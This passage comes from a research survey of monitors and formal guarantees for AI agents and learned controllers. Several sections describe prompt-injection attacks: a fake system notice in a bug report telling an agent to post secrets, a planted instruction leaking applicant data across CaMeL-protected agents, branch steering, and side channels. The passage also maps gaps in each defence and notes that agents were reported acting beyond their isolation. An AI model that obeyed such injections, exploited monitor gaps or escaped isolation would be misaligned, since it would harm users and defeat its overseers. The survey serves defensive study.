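| VeriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacks that succeeded | 51.9% → 0% | 42.1% → 63.3% |
| NOMOS, airline | Changes to data that broke the written policy | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
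| NOMOS, shop | Changes to data that broke the written policy | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |

The figures for NOMOS are the most useful, even though it did not prevent every violation, because Yu and colleagues scored the monitor against a separate set of rules that they wrote by hand. The score therefore also reflects errors in translating clauses into rules, which would not show up if the monitor were scored against its own rules. Of the 40 violations that remained in the shop, 21 broke two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules.

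The airline's 66.3 percent and the LeanGuard test's count of only 33 forbidden calls both come from τ²-bench. Much of the difference is probably due to consent. Most of the violations that Yu and colleagues counted were changes the customer had not confirmed, and Sankar and colleagues could not check for confirmation in a replay. The count also depends on how one reads the written policy, since the airline's figure without the monitor drops to 36.8 percent if a single "yes" can cover several announced changes.

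### Cedar and questions about a whole policy

A monitor can apply a policy faithfully and still allow things that nobody intended, because rules that look reasonable one at a time can combine badly. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, is designed so that a program can check for this. Its rules are permits and forbids. The default is to refuse, and a forbid always overrides a permit. Two of the refund rules fit in one permit:

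permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource) when { resource.owner == principal && context.amount <= resource.paid };

Here the principal is whoever makes the request, and the context holds details such as the amount. Now suppose somebody adds another permit so that senior staff can make goodwill payments:

permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource) when { principal.isSenior };

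One permit is enough to allow a call, so senior staff can now refund any amount on any order. The shop can detect this by writing a third policy that allows only refunds up to the price paid, then checking whether it allows everything the first two allow together. Cedar's tools translate this check into a logical formula for a solver, which would return a counterexample here, such as a senior employee refunding 500 on an order of 80. If the solver found no counterexample, the result would hold for every possible request.

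*Cedar* (2024) reports that this translation into logic is sound and complete for such comparisons. The proof was on paper at the time, with a machine-checked version under way. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a model of the language in Lean, with proofs that every evaluation finishes and that a policy which passes the type checker can't cause a type error when it runs. The proofs take up about 3.4 lines for every line of the model. Customers use a separate program written in Rust, which the developers test against the model by running both on the same inputs. In those tests, a typical decision took 10 microseconds in Rust and 6 in Lean, so the check adds almost nothing to the time a language model takes to write a call.

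Amazon now sells Cedar as a monitor for agents. According to *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), a post on the company's site, the service checks every tool call at a gateway outside the agent. Before a policy goes live, the service also checks it for rules that allow everything, refuse everything or have no effect.

Cedar keeps no record of earlier calls. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) name this as a limitation for agents, whose rules often concern the order of actions, in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. Cedar can still enforce the rule against repeated refunds, but only if the code that gathers the facts checks the log and passes in the answer. Part of the rule is then in code that Cedar's analysis doesn't cover.

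### From a written policy to formal rules

All these guarantees are relative to the formal policy, and most companies start with a document in ordinary prose. How much of it can become formal rules at all? Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, went through the policies of three benchmarks sentence by sentence. Of the 126 requirements on the agent's behaviour, they judged that software could enforce 93, or 74 percent:

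| Policy | Requirements that software can enforce |
|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 42 of 51 |
| Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 |

Most of these requirements need only simple checks, such as comparing the name on a ticket with the name of the customer. Only five need rules about the order of events or about where data came from. The medical figures are less reliable because a language model wrote the medical policy for the study.

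The requirements that software can't enforce concern tone, made-up information, the order of topics in a conversation, and matters of judgement. One airline rule says not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but a program can't reliably tell what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing such a rule with a cruder one, for example blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Software can enforce this rule, but many customers who deserve compensation would never type the word.

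These three policies were unusually precise to begin with. Hong and colleagues found that 61 percent of 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security state no requirements, and another 24 percent give only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only five have checkable rules for the agent as a whole, and all five concern agents with one narrow job.

Even a precise sentence can change meaning when it is translated into a formula. The shop policy in the Agent-C paper by Kamath and colleagues says that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula accepts the original method or any other whose identifier contains "gift_card". Taken alone, it would accept a gift card that belongs to somebody else. In the example that opens the LeanGuard paper, the attacker tries to charge a customer's money to such a card. The Agent-C paper calls the formula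 a faithful translation, and most readers would probably have agreed.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) reports how often language models write access-control policies (rules about who may do what) that match a reference policy. In an earlier study by the same group, the policies were equivalent to the reference in 45.8 percent of cases, or 93.7 percent for models that reason before they answer. For *AutoCedar*, the group tested 200 cases with policies written in Cedar. When a model wrote the policy directly, it allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 66 percent of cases.

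AutoCedar raised this to 89 percent by having a reviewer, either a person or another model, approve the meaning of the rules before any policy exists. The reviewer sees one condition at a time in plain English, next to the sentence it comes from. AutoCedar then combines the approved conditions into floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. For the refund agent, a ceiling would rule out any refund above the price paid. A floor would require the policy to allow a confirmed refund of 80 on the customer's own order, so a policy that refuses everything would fail. A model writes the final policy, and Cedar's solver checks it against the floors and ceilings and returns a counterexample if the policy violates one.

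The solver can't check whether the reviewer approved the right thing. In one of the paper's examples, an app lets band members download the tracks of a new album. If the approved vocabulary gives each user a role such as "band member", then members of any band can download the album, and every later check passes. The reviewer has to notice that the rule should refer to this album's band. It is also unclear how far to trust a model's approval, since the reviewing model may misread a sentence in the same way as the model that translated it.

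Some mistakes in compiled rules show up only when the rules are used. Yu and colleagues compiled a phone company's clause requiring the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the resulting rule did the reverse and forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule was well formed, so it passed the structural checks. When they replayed the rules on recorded conversations that an unguarded agent had completed successfully, this rule blocked 47 of 49 legitimate payment requests. Such a replay finds rules that are too strict but would not reveal a missing rule.

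Mondl and colleagues had language models translate the whole medical policy into Cedar rules, with a second model judging whether the rules matched the text. Hong and colleagues had written checks by hand for only 23 of the policy's 88 rules. On recorded runs that already obeyed those 23, the generated Cedar rules would have blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence of broader coverage, but the generated rules could equally be too strict, since they didn't measure how much legitimate work the rules would block. They do warn that developers tend to turn the protection off entirely when a policy is too restrictive.

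## Tracking untrusted data through an agent

The refund monitor checks a call using its arguments, a few trusted facts and a log of earlier calls. It has no information about where the arguments came from, which is sometimes the only difference between a harmful call and a harmless one.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that may read a database and may send email. Neither step is a problem alone, but a database read followed by an outside email could leak customer records. A monitor that keeps a log of the agent's actions could block every outside email after a database read. This would prevent the leak but also block harmless emails. To block only the leaks, the monitor has to determine whether an email contains anything from the database.

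An attacker may also try to cause the leak. Prompt injection is an attack that makes a language model follow instructions its user never intended. The indirect attacks in the LeanGuard tests were prompt injections. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of a bug report on a public code project. The report has an ordinary error message followed by a fake system notice, which contains instructions for the agent to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a reply.

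The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the bug report as one stream of text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) compares this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by fixing the command's structure before inserting the text. This works because database commands have a formal grammar, which ordinary language lacks.

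Training has made models much harder to fool. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports 949 attacks on agents with no other defence, of which none succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5 percent succeeded against Claude Fable 5. But these were fixed attacks, and an attacker who keeps trying does better. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt and 63 percent of the time with a hundred.

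### Labels

Information-flow control, a method from the 1970s, doesn't depend on the model noticing an attack. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes it in three steps:

1. Label every piece of data the agent takes in. An integrity label records whether the source is trusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read the data.
2. Pass the labels on to anything computed from the data. A result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result.
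3. Before each tool call, check the labels against a policy, then allow the call, refuse it or ask a person.

Suppose Alex's agent has read an email from Priya with unpublished sales figures and is now answering an emailed question from Marco. Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Only Alex may read a reply based on both, so the agent can't send it to Marco without approval.

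Integrity labels matter more for payments. Suppose a user types "pay the invoice that Hartley Plumbing emailed me", and the email contains a request to pay 480 into account 7731.

| Value | Source | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| "Hartley Plumbing" | The user's request | Trusted |
| Text of the email | An outside sender | Untrusted |
| Account 7731 | Copied from the email | Untrusted |
| Amount 480 | Copied from the email | Untrusted |

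The agent proposes send_money(7731, 480). A policy in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) forbids this tool whenever the recipient or the amount is untrusted, so the call doesn't run. Even if a fraudster had forged the email perfectly and put in their own account number, the check would still block the call, because it uses only the labels.

It also blocks the genuine invoice. Part of this is easy to fix. If the plumber is on the user's saved list of payees, trusted code can look up the account number under the name the user typed, which makes the number trusted. The amount still comes from the email, so the user has to approve it. Narisetty and colleagues point out that an attacker can target the person who approves, and that people who see many approval requests tire of checking them.

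Step 2 is difficult with a language model because, once the model has read the email, nobody can reliably tell which of its later words the email influenced. The safe rule is to treat everything it writes afterwards as untrusted, but then an agent that has read one email can't pay anybody, even into an account the user typed in. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general problem label explosion, where every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

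### CaMeL: plan first, read later

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It uses two models. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program before the agent reads any outside data. For the invoice, the program might be:

email = read_email("Hartley Plumbing")
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", email)
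send_money(bill.account, bill.amount)

The quarantined model reads the email but has no tools, and the privileged model never sees it. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy before every tool call.

This gives a guarantee called control-flow integrity, which means the agent's tool calls must follow a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. If the email contains the instruction "forward the whole inbox to this address", the agent can't do it, because the program has no forwarding step. The email can still change the value of bill.account, so CaMeL also needs the labels and the policy on send_money to protect the payment.

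The standard test for such systems is AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, chat and travel applications, with planted attacks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks, against 84 percent for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that when CaMeL's released code was run through an adapter, it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30 percent) with no attack present, though none of the 629 attacks succeeded.

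Task success depends heavily on the model and the setup. The privileged model has to write code that unpacks a tool's output before seeing that output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the output format to every tool description. On professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

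Researchers have since found gaps in the guarantee and extended it. Three of these developments concern the plan itself:

- **Checking the plan in advance.** CaMeLoT translates the program into a finite set of states and runs a model checker, a tool that examines every path through them. It would reject the invoice program before the agent opened the email, and the privileged model could then write a new plan that looks up the saved payee. It can also enforce rules about the future, such as "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". Its treatment of loops is cautious, so it may reject some safe plans.
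- **Branch steering.** A plan may contain "if" statements, and untrusted data can determine which branch runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows the danger for agents that operate a screen: a fake button can lead the agent into a harmful branch that was already in its plan. A later defence, in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), restricts the requests an agent may send to websites, but leaves open how to check for harmful effects behind a valid request.
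- **Side channels.** CaMeL's developers showed that an attacker can make the program fail at a point that depends on a secret, and learn something from the failure.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more basic problem when several agents work together. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. Three agents, each protected by CaMeL, shared the work. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program with an extra email step. The applicants' data leaked even though no single agent had broken its guarantee.

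They also proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any system of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted source has some request that lets untrusted data change the plan. Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents over separate channels, and an interpreter rejects any instruction built from a tool's output. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. These tests used no policies on the data, so they don't measure protection against attacks that only change a value, such as an account number.

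### FIDES: labels inside the ordinary loop

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the usual cycle in which the model sees each result and then chooses its next action. When a tool returns data that would lower the conversation's trust level, FIDES avoids label explosion by storing the data in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool or have a quarantined model process the contents.

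Some tasks can't proceed until the main model learns something about the hidden data. If the user says "if any of these emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar", the quarantined model can check the emails and return only yes or no. One bit is very unlikely to carry an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. An attacker can still get a fake meeting added to the calendar, but can't make the agent do a different task.

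The two main policies are that a consequential call may run only if the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted, and that data may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The theorem behind the second policy covers data that flows directly into a call, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. For example, if an agent orders from a pharmacy only when a confidential test is positive, the pharmacy can infer the result even if the order contains nothing from the test. Costa and colleagues decided against a stronger guarantee because it would essentially bar the agent from every public action once it had read a secret.

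With the policies on, no real injection succeeded on AgentDojo, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. The cost was in completed tasks, here with GPT-4o and no attack:

| Application | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

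The middle column shows the effect of label explosion, except in travel, where tools may run in an untrusted conversation as long as no secret leaks. GPT-4o's trouble with variables held FIDES back on travel tasks, and a stronger model, o1, raised its travel score to 68 percent. Some of the remaining failures are deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

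Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. That release treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it, so one missing label can let an attack through without breaking any rule. FIDES's security guarantees therefore depend on the labels being correct.

### Rules over the whole history

FORGE, which an earlier version of its paper called the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems, can be attached to an existing agent. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe how it records each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with an arrow to every later event it may have influenced. Policies are rules in Datalog, a query language that can follow chains of arrows of any length. The rule against leaks goes roughly like this:

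- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries a secret.
- Refuse any message to an outsider that is tainted and carries a secret.

Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document, then an internal file, and then tries to email an outsider. FORGE blocks the email because arrows lead to it from both files. If the agent had read only the vendor's document, FORGE would allow the email.

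Like LeanGuard's theorem, FORGE's guarantee that a denied call never runs depends on accurate facts and a monitor that no call can bypass. FORGE's facts include the arrows in the graph. A missing arrow can hide a leak, and an unnecessary one may block a legitimate call.

Because the rules are separate from the agent, Palumbo and colleagues could compare policies on the same system. An ordinary GPT-4o agent completed 33.2 percent of AgentDojo tasks with the FIDES policy, and 62.5 percent with rules that check whether the user requested the action and whether its target comes from an acceptable source. Attacks succeeded less than 1 percent of the time under both, compared with 14.1 percent when the agent's only defence was a repeated reminder of the user's request. Without either policy, the agent completed 83.7 percent of tasks. The comparison is a little unfair to FIDES, because the agent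 lacked FIDES's hidden variables, and the full system completed about half of the tasks in Costa and colleagues' tests. Still, the results suggest that an agent can complete more tasks when the policy checks where each argument came from than when it distrusts everything after the first untrusted document.

Kaptein and colleagues generalise the idea by defining a policy as a function of the acting agent, the path it has taken so far, the action it proposes, and the state of the organisation. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the path. The organisation's state matters when agents interact. For example, a bank's advisory agent may read about a pending deal and then delegate a task to a trading agent on the other side of an information barrier. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so only a check that covers both paths can find the breach.

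Their function returns the probability of a violation, whereas Palumbo and colleagues' rules return a definite allow or deny. The organisation sets a limit on the expected number of violations. A proof could show that the software applies that limit correctly, but not that the probabilities are right. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

### Proving the framework around the agent

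All these systems rely on software that might have bugs. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove properties of the agent framework, the program that receives the model's proposed actions and carries them out. The proof assumes the model may return any action of the permitted types at any time.

It compares two descriptions of the framework. The abstract one contains only what is needed to state the policy, and the detailed one follows the actual program. Dafny checks that:

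1. every step of the abstract version obeys the policy, whatever action arrives;
2. the two versions start in matching states;
3. every step of the detailed version has a matching abstract step, for the same action;
4. whenever an abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed step it matches.

By induction, the detailed version obeys the policy after any sequence of actions. Like the proof of the refund limit, this theorem doesn't depend on the model.

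Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small framework, using an interface with four action types. The agent can read files only inside its workspace, can call only tools on an approved list, and can't exceed a set number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

One of their experiments shows how a proof can pass every automatic check and still guarantee nothing. The property template had no field for one of an agent's sensitive effects, and a model that could see the agent's code left the nearest field blank. The safety condition applied to every entry in that field, so with no entries it was always true.

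The theorem applies to the real world only if every outside effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and the proof's model represents it, an assumption called effect exclusivity. A direct network connection, a flaw in the operating system or a bug in the Python runtime would violate this assumption. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that agents in a July 2026 evaluation had acted beyond their intended isolation, so developers have to establish that the assumption holds for the real system.

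A wide interface also weakens the result. If one permitted action is "run any shell command", the proof shows only that the agent runs shell commands. The PocketFlow policy doesn't track data, so if a payment tool is on the approved list, the agent can still pay the forged invoice.

### What no label catches

A label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. If the plumber bills 480 for a job that cost 380, the label "from an email" is correct, but a user who approves the payment still overpays. The same problem arises in any field where the policy accepts untrusted text, such as the body of a message. Costa and colleagues describe an email with hidden instructions to produce an empty summary. The quarantined model may comply, and the agent then sends the useless summary to the right person as planned. CaMeL's goals explicitly exclude such attacks. As in the LeanGuard tests,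 the attacks that still succeeded against FORGE all took effect in the agent's replies.

The starting labels can be wrong too. Most of these systems trust whatever the user types, so a user who pastes an attacker's text into the request marks it as trusted.

Labels also don't prevent harm within the permissions an agent already has. Even if all the data is trusted, a model that misreads the request can delete the wrong file. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the description of the one untrusted transaction, and the model never looked at it. The model judged a payment suspicious from its size alone and changed the password, which AgentDojo counted as a success. If the payment had been the user's rent, the labels would have allowed the same change.

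## Safety proofs for systems with a learned part

A safety proof for a physical system has to describe the physics as well as the software, and show that a safe action is always still available. This is because a car, for example, keeps moving even when software refuses an acceleration, whereas usually nothing happens when a monitor refuses a tool call.

The usual way to build such a proof around a neural network is to split it in two at some condition C:

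1. The learned part always meets condition C.
2. The rest of the system is safe whenever C holds.

Together these premises imply that the whole system is safe. We can prove the first without modeling the physics, and the second without knowing the network's weights. To establish the first premise, either ordinary software can enforce C while the system runs, or a verifier can prove that the network satisfies C without that enforcement.

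The rule applies only if both proofs use the same C, including the same units and the same choice between "less than" and "at most". If the first proof covers only a limited range of situations, the second must also show that the system never leaves that range.

### A braking shield

Suppose a network drives a car towards a red light and may propose any acceleration up to 2 m/s². Software checks each proposal and can replace it with full braking at 5 m/s². The checks come at most 0.1 seconds apart. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, give the gap the car needs before it may accelerate:

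needed gap = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

Here v is the speed, a the acceleration, T the time to the next check and b the braking strength. The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next check, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 10 m/s, this gives 1 + 0.01 + 10.4, or about 11.4 metres.

If the gap is 12 metres, the software allows the acceleration. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 10.99 metres and the car is moving at 10.2 m/s, a speed from which it can stop in 10.4 metres. If the gap is 11 metres, the software brakes instead, and the car stops after 10 metres, leaving a gap of 1 metre.

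The proof that this always works uses the invariant that the gap is at least v²/(2b), the distance the car needs to stop. If the software allows an acceleration, the check guarantees that the invariant will still hold at the next check. If it brakes, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the invariant still holds. A car that satisfies the invariant has stopped by the time its gap reaches zero. Selvaraj and colleagues proved this in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. The proof covers all positive values of the limits a, b and T, and any nominal controller that keeps its proposals within them.

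They also found that the formula is easy to misuse. If the software applies it to a proposal to brake gently, the result can be wrong when the car stops before the next check. For a car travelling at 2 m/s, with a proposal to brake at 3 m/s² and one second between checks, the formula gives a needed gap of 0.6 metres, but the car needs 0.67. The formula in effect lets the car roll backwards after it stops, which makes the needed gap too small. KeYmaera X rejects the formula in a model where a step can have any length up to T. In a model where every step lasts exactly T, the wrong formula is provable, because that model excludes runs in which the car stops early.

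### If the brakes are weaker than assumed

On a wet road the brakes may slow the car at only 4 m/s². The needed gap is then about 14 metres, but the software still uses 11.4 metres. At 12 metres it allows the acceleration, and the car hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s.

By then a collision was unavoidable, since the car needed 12.5 metres to stop even if it braked immediately. Earlier, at 13 metres, immediate braking would have stopped the car in time, but the software allowed it to accelerate there too, and after that it could no longer stop in time. The theorem is still true of a car that brakes at 5 m/s², but it doesn't apply to this one.

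The proof similarly assumes that the obstacle's position may change between checks, but never to a point where the car can no longer stop. The theorem therefore does not cover a child who runs into the road 8 metres ahead, a case in which no controller could have guaranteed safety.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) accounts for uncertain braking strength by using a range of values. The check assumes the weakest braking for the controlled car and the strongest for the car in front. If both cars drive at 10 m/s and the range runs from 4 to 8 m/s², the car in front may stop in 6.25 metres while the one behind needs 12.5. The gap must therefore be at least 6.25 metres, plus an allowance for the car's length and the time between checks. If the check had assumed 5 m/s² for both cars, the required gap before that allowance would have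 been zero. The guarantee holds for a trip of any length, even if the braking force varies within the range. The drawback is a longer gap on dry roads.

### Switches, shields and barrier functions

Engineers call the arrangement in the braking example the Simplex architecture. A complex, unverified controller drives the vehicle, and a simple, verified controller takes over when a check fails. Selvaraj and colleagues call these the nominal controller and the safety controller.

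Shields are a related technique from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Without a shield, such an agent has to crash to learn that crashing is bad. A shield limits the agent to provably safe actions, both during training and afterwards. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a definition in which the shield changes an action only when the agent's own choice is not allowed.

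A shield can choose a milder action than a switch. Suppose the car is 11.2 metres from the light, and the network gives a probability of 50 percent to accelerating, 40 percent to holding its speed and 10 percent to braking. Accelerating needs 11.4 metres, so both designs block it. A switch would then brake as hard as possible. A shield of the kind Prebet and colleagues describe would take the most probable action that passes the check. Here that is holding speed, which needs exactly 11 metres.

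A barrier function does the same job without a sharp line between "allow" and "brake". It is a number B computed from the state of the system, positive inside a safe region and zero on its edge. The controller must limit how fast B falls, and the limit tightens as B gets smaller. In the braking example, a natural choice for B is the spare gap, which is the gap minus v²/(2b). One common rule is that the rate at which B falls, per second, may not exceed B itself. At 10 m/s, the car may accelerate at 2 m/s² only if the gap is at least 24 metres. At 20 metres it may hold its speed, at 15 it must brake at 2.5 m/s² at least, and at 10 it must brake at the full 5.

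The car stops smoothly but starts to slow down much earlier than it has to. If B may fall ten times as fast, the threshold for accelerating drops from 24 metres to 11.4, about the same as the shield's. The theory assumes that the controller corrects itself continuously, so a real one that acts every tenth of a second needs a small extra margin.

All these methods need a model of how the system moves, and the guarantee is weaker if that model is learned from data. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the probability of staying safe above a chosen threshold, but only with a stated confidence that the learned model is right. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* describes a conflict between safety and exploration when a shield improves as the agent gathers data, because gathering that data includes trying actions the shield currently blocks.

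### How much performance a shield costs

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shield doesn't have to make the agent worse at its task, as many researchers have assumed it does. The shield in the proof is a filter that overrides an action if and only if the action would take the system out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. An agent that trains with this filter, and keeps it afterwards, eventually does as well as the best possible agent that never fails. This is because the filter never blocks anything a perfectly safe agent would do, so the agent can still learn the best safe behaviour.

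The comparison is with the best safe agent. If the fastest route carries a small risk of a crash, the filter makes the agent take a slower one, as it should.

The experiments used a simulated two-wheeled robot with two tasks, reaching a goal between pillars and circling quickly inside a walled square. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the robot then came safely to a stop. With this filter, the robot never hit anything over five training runs per task, and it scored as well as or better than robots trained without a filter. It also learned the circling task faster, probably because it wasted no time on crashes. A second filter used a neural network to estimate which states were safe. It had no safety guarantee and let some collisions through, though fewer than with no filter.

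Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to learn a task while avoiding lava. With a shield that limited the probability of a violation but did not exclude it, the agent reached a high reward early and broke the safety rule only a few times. Without a shield, it also learned the task reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. The shield helped a great deal when there was little data. With more data the unshielded methods caught up, so the shield had not prevented near-optimal behaviour.

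These are small simulated tasks, and the theorem assumes a perfect filter. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact method for computing one doesn't scale beyond six continuous state variables. Practical filters are often stricter than necessary. The simplest design by Selvaraj and colleagues checks every proposal as if the car were about to accelerate as hard as it can. At 11.2 metres it would brake fully even if the network had proposed holding its speed. Their more permissive design checks the acceleration the network proposed. They warn that a provably safe controller that often brakes hard may still put users off.

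Performance also suffers if the network learned its task without the shield. Suppose the car in the example always proposes 2 m/s² and starts 11.3 metres from the light at 10 m/s. The software brakes at the first two checks, allows the acceleration at the third and brakes again at the fourth. The passengers go from hard braking to acceleration and back within half a second. Several studies cited by Oh and colleagues observed such "chattering".

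Training with the shield in place avoids this, but the learning algorithm has to account for the shield changing the network's actions. If the network proposes to accelerate and the shield brakes, the reward results from braking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends learning from the action the system carried out. Oh and colleagues instead treat the shield as part of the environment, so the network learns what happens when it proposes an action. That also works, as long as the shield stays in place after training.

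### Proving that the network meets the condition

The other way to establish the first premise is to prove that the network never proposes a forbidden action. Then the system needs no shield while it runs, which matters most where there is no obvious safe fallback. For the braking example, the specification would be:

for every speed and gap that satisfy the invariant, the network's proposed acceleration passes the check

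This covers every state the car can reach, so it is much broader than local robustness. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) introduced the method, called VerSAILLE. If a network passes the check, the safety theorem proved for the physical model also holds for the network, with no time limit. The stopping distance contains the square of the speed, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so the paper also introduced NCubeV, a verifier that can handle such terms.

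Prebet and colleagues tried this on two networks trained to drive in a highway simulator, and both failed. Checking the first took 3.6 hours and found 538 crashes in the simulator's default setting, including some that the car could have avoided by braking. Checking an improved version took 1.9 hours and found 4,852. These are counts of examples, not crash rates, so they don't show which network drives worse.

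Prebet and colleagues also found that the simulator did not match its written specification. In the specification, the action "brake" always slows the car down. In the simulator's standard setup, it lowers a target speed by one notch. A car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by setting the target to 15 and speeding up. A correct proof based on the written specification would not have applied to that car. The networks that failed were new ones they had trained, whose actions matched the specification better.

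### Learned certificates

In the braking example, a person can write down the invariant. For a system with more complicated motion, nobody may know a suitable formula, so researchers train a second network as the barrier function and then verify it. They do the same with Lyapunov functions, which show that a system settles at a target. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path the system can take. Verifying the learned drone controller described earlier, which took about 22 hours, was a problem of this type.

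If a verifier proves that the function meets the conditions, the safety theorem applies no matter how the function was found, even if its training was guesswork.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, check two conditions over a bounded range of states. The learned B must be negative at every unsafe state. Wherever B is zero or positive, some permitted control must keep it from falling too fast. The second condition depends on how fast B changes, so the verifier must bound the network's slopes as well as its outputs. Vertovec and colleagues extended CROWN's linear bounds to the slopes. Their tool divides the range of states into triangles (or their equivalents in higher dimensions), tries to prove both conditions on each, and splits a triangle across its longest edge when the bounds are too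 loose.

The new method verified six barrier functions for systems with two to four state variables, running on a graphics card from 2016. It took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on two of them, where dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear formulas, took 635 and 1,820. On two others, the new method took 25 and 145 seconds and dReal timed out. The slowest of the six took the new method 2,147 seconds and involved about three million regions. The number of regions can grow exponentially with each added state variable, so verifying a robot with dozens of state variables could be much harder.

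For a system with a control input, a verified barrier function proves that a safe control always exists, but not that the learned controller picks one. The system still needs a filter that chooses a control satisfying the barrier condition, or a separate proof about the controller.

### Following the closed loop

If no invariant is known, a verifier can compute which states the system might reach. This is called reachability analysis of the closed loop, the cycle in which the controller acts on the physical system and then reads its new state. The verifier starts with a set of possible states and over-estimates the outputs the network may produce for them. It uses these outputs to over-estimate the states the physical system may reach by the next control step, then repeats the process. If the over-estimated states never include an unsafe one, the system cannot reach an unsafe state from any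 of the starting states.

The over-estimates compound at each step, as they do at each layer of a deep network, so the proofs cover only a few seconds of a trip.

An annual friendly competition tests the tools for this. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools did on 12 problems. The table gives the time in seconds that three of them took to find a proof:

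| System | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Turning rigid body | 6 | 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s | Unknown | 67 | 825 |
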